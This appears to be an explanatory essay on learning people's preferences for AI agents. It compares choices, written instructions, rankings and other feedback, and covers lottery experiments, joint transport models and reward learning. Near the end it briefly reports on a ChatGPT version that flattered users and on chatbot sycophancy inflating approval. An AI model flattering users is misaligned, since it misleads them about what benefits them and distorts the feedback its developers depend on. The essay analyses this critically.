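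Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can mislead too. They propose a stricter test of choices, in which a violation requires more than half of people to take the safer option in the first pair and more than half to take the riskier one in the second. The noisy woman's choices would not count as a violation, since she usually picks the safer option in both pairs. Even so, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect under this test, and 7% show the reverse. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, also conclude from new experiments that noise can't explain the effect.

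The numbers in the lotteries also matter. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tested 20 combinations of probabilities on 2,102 people in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), the source of Ellis and Huang's design. The common-ratio effect appeared for numbers like those above but vanished when the second pair was scaled down only slightly. They estimate that about half of the variation in people's valuations reflects real differences in preference.

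Ellis and Huang's count therefore probably mixes unusual preferences with careless choices. Careless subjects would be hard to predict from anything, and their written instructions may have been careless too. If so, the table would look the same even if unusual preferences were no harder to describe.

### Why the instructions fell short

Ellis and Huang used each subject's instruction to predict the 13 choices that subject had just made. The predictions were only 70% correct, although subjects could see their choices while writing. Given the same choices and directions, Claude wrote descriptions that correctly predicted 80% of those choices and 73% of the new ones. Text can therefore contain nearly all the useful information in the choices, and Claude can read it. Ellis and Huang conclude that the subjects' difficulty was in putting their preferences into words.

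Lack of effort may partly explain this. Subjects had to spend only 60 seconds on the writing screen, and their instructions averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. They also had little to gain. In most pairs, the average values of the two lotteries differed by less than a dollar, and the instruction decided the payment at most half the time, so making it three points more accurate would have earned a subject a cent or two. People who were delegating their savings might write more.

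An AI also doesn't always write better descriptions than the subjects do. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it was 71% accurate using its own descriptions and 72% accurate using the subjects'. It reached 74% with Claude's descriptions, so the weakness was in the descriptions GPT-5.4 wrote.

People also differ in how well they instruct an AI agent, an ability that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) call "machine fluency". In their study, *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and they depended on who had written the instructions.

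Even a clearly written description of someone's preferences can mislead an AI if the person is wrong about their own reasons. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found that people named urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. They also seemed to underestimate how much the effort of writing an email mattered. An agent that followed their explanation would offer help with the wrong emails.

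Concrete requests may be more reliable than general ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who cared more about a quality favored chatbots that other people considered strong on it, but they did not favor answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. By contrast, people who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave less credit for length.

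In that study, personal information of any kind improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone likes improved them by 1.11. The nine points that personal choices added in the lottery experiment may therefore be unusual. With lotteries, one number captures much of the difference between people, but chatbot answers vary in many ways, and most people had rated answers in only about six conversations.

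### Trusting the wrong source

When subjects decided what to give the agent, 61% gave it their choices and the rest gave it their instruction. Overall, 64% picked a source that was at least as accurate as the other. That share was only 53% among those who picked the instruction, so nearly half of them would have done better to give the agent their choices. Most subjects picked the source they expected to be more accurate, but they were often wrong about which one was and overestimated the difference.

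This may make people look worse at judging than they are. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 questions per person, so which one did better was often luck. Someone could choose the source that was generally better for her and still end up in the wrong group.

The AI models also had trouble weighing the two sources. When Claude received both, it got 72% right, less than with the choices alone. Where the text and the choices led to different predictions, Claude followed the text 66% of the time, but the three-point gap overall implies that the choices were right in about 56% of these cases. In the same cases, GPT-5.4 followed the text only 40% of the time and was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude.

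GPT-5.4 thus did slightly better than if it had always followed the choices. The instructions may have contained something the choices lacked, though a difference this small could be chance. Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude follows text more because Anthropic trains it on written principles, whereas OpenAI relies on human feedback. They didn't test this, and the two models differ in many other ways.

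### What counts as a correct prediction

All these scores measure agreement with a later set of choices, so the standard is itself a revealed preference. Suppose a subject writes "always take the higher average payment", then misreads a complicated lottery and takes the lower one. Her instruction counts as wrong, although she might stand by it if someone pointed out the mistake. If she makes the same mistake in both rounds, her earlier choices count as correctly predicting the later one. To find out which source better reflects what people want, researchers could show subjects the cases where their instructions and choices conflict and ask which option they would keep after thinking it over.

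The new questions also closely resembled the old ones. Most used slightly different numbers, although two multiplied the prizes by ten. That favors learning from choices, because an agent can look for the most similar earlier question. An instruction such as "never risk money I can't afford to lose" might be more useful for choosing insurance or a pension, where a record of three-dollar lotteries is little help. Ellis and Huang didn't test decisions that different from the original questions.

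The researchers also chose lotteries to avoid temptation and the wish to look good, two common reasons people's choices differ from what they say they prefer. It is therefore more reasonable to treat a later choice between lotteries as the right answer than a choice someone makes while scrolling through a feed on impulse.

### Letting the AI ask

The subjects had to write their instructions without help. An AI could instead ask them questions, which might bring up the long layover before the AI booked the flight. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier framework, GATE, in which a model questions people in ordinary language to work out what they want.

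Newer systems choose their questions more carefully. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), one AI agent interviews a person about their taste in pictures while another summarizes the answers, forms hypotheses and proposes what to explore next. The system then predicted the person's ratings of new images better than human predictors did. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) combines a conversation with a model of the user's utilities and uses that model to select the next question. In tests on investment portfolios, it gave better recommendations after a few questions than a language model alone did.

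But those portfolio tests used simulated users, who have preferences specified by the researcher and can report them when asked. Ellis and Huang's subjects struggled to report theirs, so a method could do well in simulation and still fail with people who don't know how risk-averse they are.

An interviewer can also ask people to choose between options. In one set of directions, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) tells a model to offer levels, such as simple everyday language or some technical terms, and then to write a profile that cites the person's answers as evidence. An agent that manages money could likewise ask whether someone would take $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4, write a description from several such answers, and let the person correct it. The person would then only have to recognize an accurate description of their taste, which may be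 easier than writing one.

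## How the forms of data compare and what to do when they conflict

An agent that learns from both a person's choices and her description of her taste needs a way to proceed when the two disagree. How it should proceed depends partly on what each form of data can show. In this table, "differences" means differences in utility.

| Data | What it measures | When a utility function can represent it | What it identifies | Typical failure |
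|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | What someone buys at given prices | Revealed preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference | Part of the order | A habit looks like a preference |
| Action sequences | The route someone takes to a goal | The utility of a route is the sum of its steps' rewards | Order of routes; differences if the noise model is right | A false belief looks like a taste |
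| Engagement | Clicks, replies and time spent | People engage most with what they want to see | Neither, without a model of impulse | An angry reply looks like interest |
| Pairwise comparisons | Which of two options is better | The odds of winning multiply to 1 around every loop | Order; differences if the noise is independent and equal | A trivial but obvious improvement looks important |
| Rankings | The order of a whole list | Each rank is a fresh choice among the options left, with the same utilities | Order; differences if the noise is the same at every rank | Near-copies split the first places |
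| Top-k picks | The best few of a list | As for rankings | Order, except among the options left out | A mediocre option looks no better than a dangerous one |
| Ratings | A grade for each option | Higher grades mean higher utility, and the person's cut-offs stay fixed | Order, with many ties; differences if the steps are equal | People use the same scale differently |
| Prices | What an improvement is worth in money | Utility is linear in money | Differences, for one person | Prices barely rise with the size of the improvement |
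| Written instructions | A person's account of what she wants | The text implies a complete and consistent order | Often neither | The person leaves out what she didn't think of |

The more information a form of data provides, the more an analyst has to assume about how the person produced it. Learning from someone's pick of the best two answers only requires assuming that she can identify them. The prices she puts on answers also show how much better one is than another, but only if a dollar means the same to her on every prompt. Comparisons and rankings show the size of differences only through an assumption about noise, so correcting a misspelled word can produce the same score gap as correcting a fatal dose.

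A richer format may also add little that a developer needs. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) estimates how much labelers' comparisons, scores and comments each help recover the overall preference in a public data set. The comparisons supplied most of the information, and the scores and comments added a modest amount. This test favors comparisons, because the target was itself a preference between two answers. The comments were more useful for explaining why labelers disagreed.

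Real consequences remove hypothetical bias but not other problems with choice data. Most of the Dutch subjects made some inconsistent choices even with real money at stake, people spend time on feeds they can't stop scrolling, and a driver who wrongly thinks a road is closed takes a detour.

### Pooling real and hypothetical choices

Transport planners combined forms of data long before AI developers did. Records of real trips can't show how people would respond to a new service, and because slower options tend to be cheaper, they may not show whether travelers care more about time or money. A survey can help with both problems. Around 1990, the transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed fitting one model to both trip records and survey answers.

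The method assumes that people trade off time and money in the same way in both settings, but that one setting may be noisier. Let xᵢ be the time and cost of option i, and θ the weights people give them. Then

P(real choice of i) = exp(θ·xᵢ + aᵢ) / Σ exp(θ·xⱼ + aⱼ),

P(survey choice of i) = exp(μ(θ·xᵢ + bᵢ)) / Σ exp(μ(θ·xⱼ + bⱼ)).

The constants aᵢ and bᵢ cover everything else that draws people to an option in each setting. The noise scale μ is below 1 if survey answers are noisier than real choices. The analyst picks the parameter values that maximize the joint likelihood, which is the product of these probabilities over every trip and survey answer. Suppose real choices imply utility gaps of 1 and 2 between three options, and survey answers imply gaps of 0.5 and 1. Setting μ to 0.5 reconciles them, and the survey answers then help estimate the gaps.

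*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) applied the method to a Japanese rail route. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car passengers would switch if it ran more trains with high-grade carriages. Only four of the 26 daily trains had them, and those were always full. The survey asked people to rank rail, bus and car under several scenarios, including one with 13 such trains a day. The joint model predicted that running 13 would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%, and that cutting rail travel time by 10% would add only 0.2 points. The model's near-perfect match to the existing shares is not evidence that these forecasts were right, because the constants fitted to real trips guarantee that match.

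Some of the results suggest that the two kinds of data shouldn't have been combined. Morikawa and colleagues had to estimate separate constants for each kind because the constants differed so much. The trade-offs, which they pooled, also seem to differ. An hour saved on a business trip was worth about 1,500 yen according to real trips, 400 according to the survey and 560 according to both together. These estimates are imprecise, so chance could explain some of the gap.

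SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo* describes a standard check, the Swait–Louviere test, which compares the fit of the joint model with that of two separate models. For the rail data, twice the loss in log-likelihood is 14.3. If people made the same trade-offs in both settings, a value above 7.8 would occur less than 5% of the time. The figure of 560 yen may therefore be an average of two different preferences rather than a better measurement of one.

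The test isn't decisive here, because it treats every answer as independent, but most passengers in the survey answered several questions. *Combining RP and SP data* raises the same objection to a popular method of pooling. The survey model also used data only from bus and car passengers, who may care less about time than rail passengers do.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this approach to behavior that doesn't look like a choice. The analyst has to specify what else the person could have done, and what each possibility would have meant for a robot's behavior. The probability that the person does c is then

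P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers everything she could have done, ψ(c) is the robot behavior that c stands for, r is the reward for that behavior, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option.

If a person compares two clips, each clip stands for itself, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Switching a robot off stands for the robot staying where it is, and leaving it on stands for the robot finishing its plan, so if she switches it off, that is evidence that staying put has the higher reward. Instructions work similarly. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction to keep out of the water, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so. Once the analyst counts that among her options, the instruction suggests that she wants the robot to go somewhere.

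Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This is the planners' joint likelihood with more kinds of data. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses to give is informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which suggests that its plan was very bad.

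The formula depends on β, which many researchers set to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested how the choice of β affects learning, using simulated people in a small grid world, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Overestimating people's reliability did far more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treats their mistakes as deliberate. The researchers estimated β by giving people a known goal and measuring how well they pursued it. This estimate helped even when people made some systematic errors, such as being shortsighted, but not when they were too optimistic. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) similarly reports that the inferred reward consistently improved as the response model did.

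The value of β also affects which form of data is worth collecting. A careful person's demonstration is very informative, because she preferred it to every other route she could have taken. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative when the person is careless, because a well-chosen pair leaves out the options that would reveal little. In their study of seven people, estimating β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

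*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for whole groups of similar situations) and comparisons of descriptions. The tests used ten simulated environments, most of them involving robots that walk, run or swim. For each type of feedback, the researchers generated 10,000 pieces from agents and rewards they already knew, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train a new agent.

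No type of feedback was best everywhere, and other types matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for chatbots. The two kinds of description generally did best, and they also held up well when the researchers added noise. But each description gave the average true reward for its group of situations, which no real person could supply. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted the agent's performance. A humanoid robot trained on demonstrations did nearly as well as the expert, although its learned reward had little in common with the true one.

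They then combined the six types by averaging the reward models. The combined model did as well as the best single type on one running robot, but on a walking robot it did no better than the single types did on average. Separately trained reward models can differ in scale and potential shaping, so their average may not be meaningful.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fitting one reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together, each with its own response model. In its scoring, 0 is random behavior and 100 is roughly what training on the true reward achieves. Across three grid worlds and a lunar landing task, the joint method scored between 94 and 100, and averaging separate models scored between 47 and 94. But demonstrations alone scored 116 on the landing task, so adding the other types lowered the score. On the grid worlds, a single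 informative type often beat a mixture with the same total amount of feedback, so part of the benefit of combining types came from having more data. The joint method performed well even when its assumptions about comparisons, ratings or stops were wrong, but wrong assumptions about demonstrations cut its performance by half or more.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each resolves something the other can't. It adds that most sources leave similar ambiguities unless the environment changes. For instance, asking drivers to compare routes between two places reveals no more about potential shaping than watching them drive.

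### When two forms measure different things

In the simulations by Metz and colleagues and by Baur and colleagues, all the feedback for a task came from one reward function, so the forms of feedback could differ in noise but not in the preferences they measured. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that eight human participants, unlike a simulated rater, often gave different ratings to behavior that had earned about the same reward. They may have been careless or cared about something the reward left out.

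*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Suppose she eats cake on 88% of mornings, and on 88% of evenings says she wants toast the next day. In a Bradley–Terry model, these are utility gaps of 2 in opposite directions. The result of pooling them depends on details unrelated to Alice.

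| How the analyst pools the data | Best-fitting account of Alice |
|---|---|
| One noise scale, equal numbers of meals and statements | She is indifferent |
| Separate noise scales, more meals | She prefers cake, and her statements are random |
| Separate noise scales, more statements | She prefers toast, and her meals are random |

All three accounts are wrong, since both her meals and her statements are highly consistent. A noise scale can shrink a gap but can't reverse it, so the model fits best by shrinking the gap with less data behind it to zero. A platform that pooled billions of clicks with a few thousand survey answers in this way would treat the survey as noise, however consistent the answers were.

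Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that at least one response model must be wrong. Alice may have praised toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. They suggest that an AI system should become less certain when its sources conflict, and consider a range of reward functions, including ones that lead to behavior between what the two sources imply. In their simulated kitchen, cake and toast both start with dough, so a sensible robot makes the dough and then waits to learn more. A system that considers more possibilities is less likely to miss the right one, but it also has less reason to act. Their method balanced these two concerns better than the alternatives they tested, although the robot occasionally did nothing.

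They give a similar example with flights. Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. Her options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. An agent that averaged the weights from her request and her past bookings would buy the five-hour flight, which is neither the shortest nor the cheapest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the agent should ask her first. That is good advice for flights, but her answer would be another stated preference. If she always asks for toast in the evening and cake in the morning, asking again won't settle which request should count.

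### Which should prevail

Economists have traditionally trusted choices because people know more about their own lives than an observer does, and they live with the results when they choose badly. An outsider who overrules them may just be imposing a different taste. Choices also did slightly better than instructions in the lottery experiment, though the standard there was itself a choice. But choices can conflict. If someone deletes an app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday, trusting choices doesn't help us decide which one to follow. People also make some choices because they misunderstand what is on offer, which may be why users kept returning to a version of ChatGPT that flattered them.

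Considered statements have the advantage that people can make them when they aren't hungry or scrolling through a feed. They can also cover options nobody has offered yet. But people's answers depend on the question, such as whether a researcher asks what they "actually" or "ideally" want to read, or asks them to rate chatbot responses or compare them. People can also be wrong about themselves even after thinking carefully, as they were about why they wanted help with their emails.

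In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying on choices but taking account of the conditions in which people make them. Under their rule, toast is better than cake for Alice if she never chooses cake when toast is available, under any condition that counts. This relation can't form a cycle, because if A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, she could choose nothing from a menu of all three. But the rule often gives no answer. If Alice orders toast when she decides the night before and cake when she decides at breakfast, the rule ranks neither above the other.

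An analyst can get an answer by excluding choices made under some conditions, but this requires evidence beyond the choices themselves. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the street and step in front of cars coming from the right. The visitors clearly hadn't seen the traffic, so their choice isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. An analyst can likewise ignore the trips the driver made while she wrongly thought the short road was closed.

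It works less well for Alice, who understands what she is choosing when she picks cake. An analyst who excludes her breakfast choices on the grounds that hungry people choose badly has already assumed that toast is better for her. The same problem affects models of social media that treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are evidence of what would benefit a person, and that satisfying them isn't in itself what makes her better off. They are good evidence only if she is well informed and is thinking about her own interests. On this view, when Alice's meals conflict with her statements, an observer can look for reasons to doubt either one, and can also use other evidence, such as how she feels an hour later. But this requires some independent idea of what is good for Alice, and people disagree about that. Even if toast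 would be better for her, the fact that what she eats is her decision may be a good reason to serve her the cake.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences change with context, and a utility function leaves out the reasons. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing a route might be one such task. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards for its role that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

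A role can settle some conflicts that the data can't. A waiter should bring Alice the cake she orders, and a dietitian she has hired may remind her what she said last night. The ChatGPT update gives this some support, because testers who knew OpenAI's written standards noticed a problem that users' approval had hidden. But someone has to write the standards, and finding out which ones people would agree to means asking or observing them, which brings back the difficulties of stated and revealed preferences. It may still be easier to agree that an assistant shouldn't flatter people than to work out what each person wants from it.

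Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't separate preferences from errors, has warned that choosing one method may not be enough. In everyday life, people's choices, statements and later regrets mostly agree, so it matters little which of them a system learns from. He compares this to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where air pressure and temperature are equally good guides to the weather. If the weather were more varied, the two would no longer always agree. Similarly, a powerful AI system could put people in situations so unfamiliar that the usual signs of what they want conflict. Armstrong concludes that we need a theory of what human values are, because without one we would have no basis for choosing among the methods. Some people would leave this work to wiser versions of ourselves, but he doubts that they would notice every problem.

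Chatbots may already have created a mild case of this. When people return to a human adviser, that is usually reasonable evidence that the advice was useful. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that it is weaker evidence when the adviser agrees with nearly everything people say, and few people used to have an adviser like that. After each update, a developer could compare approval and return visits with the results users report weeks later. If approval and return visits rise while those results get worse, approval is probably no longer good evidence of benefit, and the developer should stop treating it as such.
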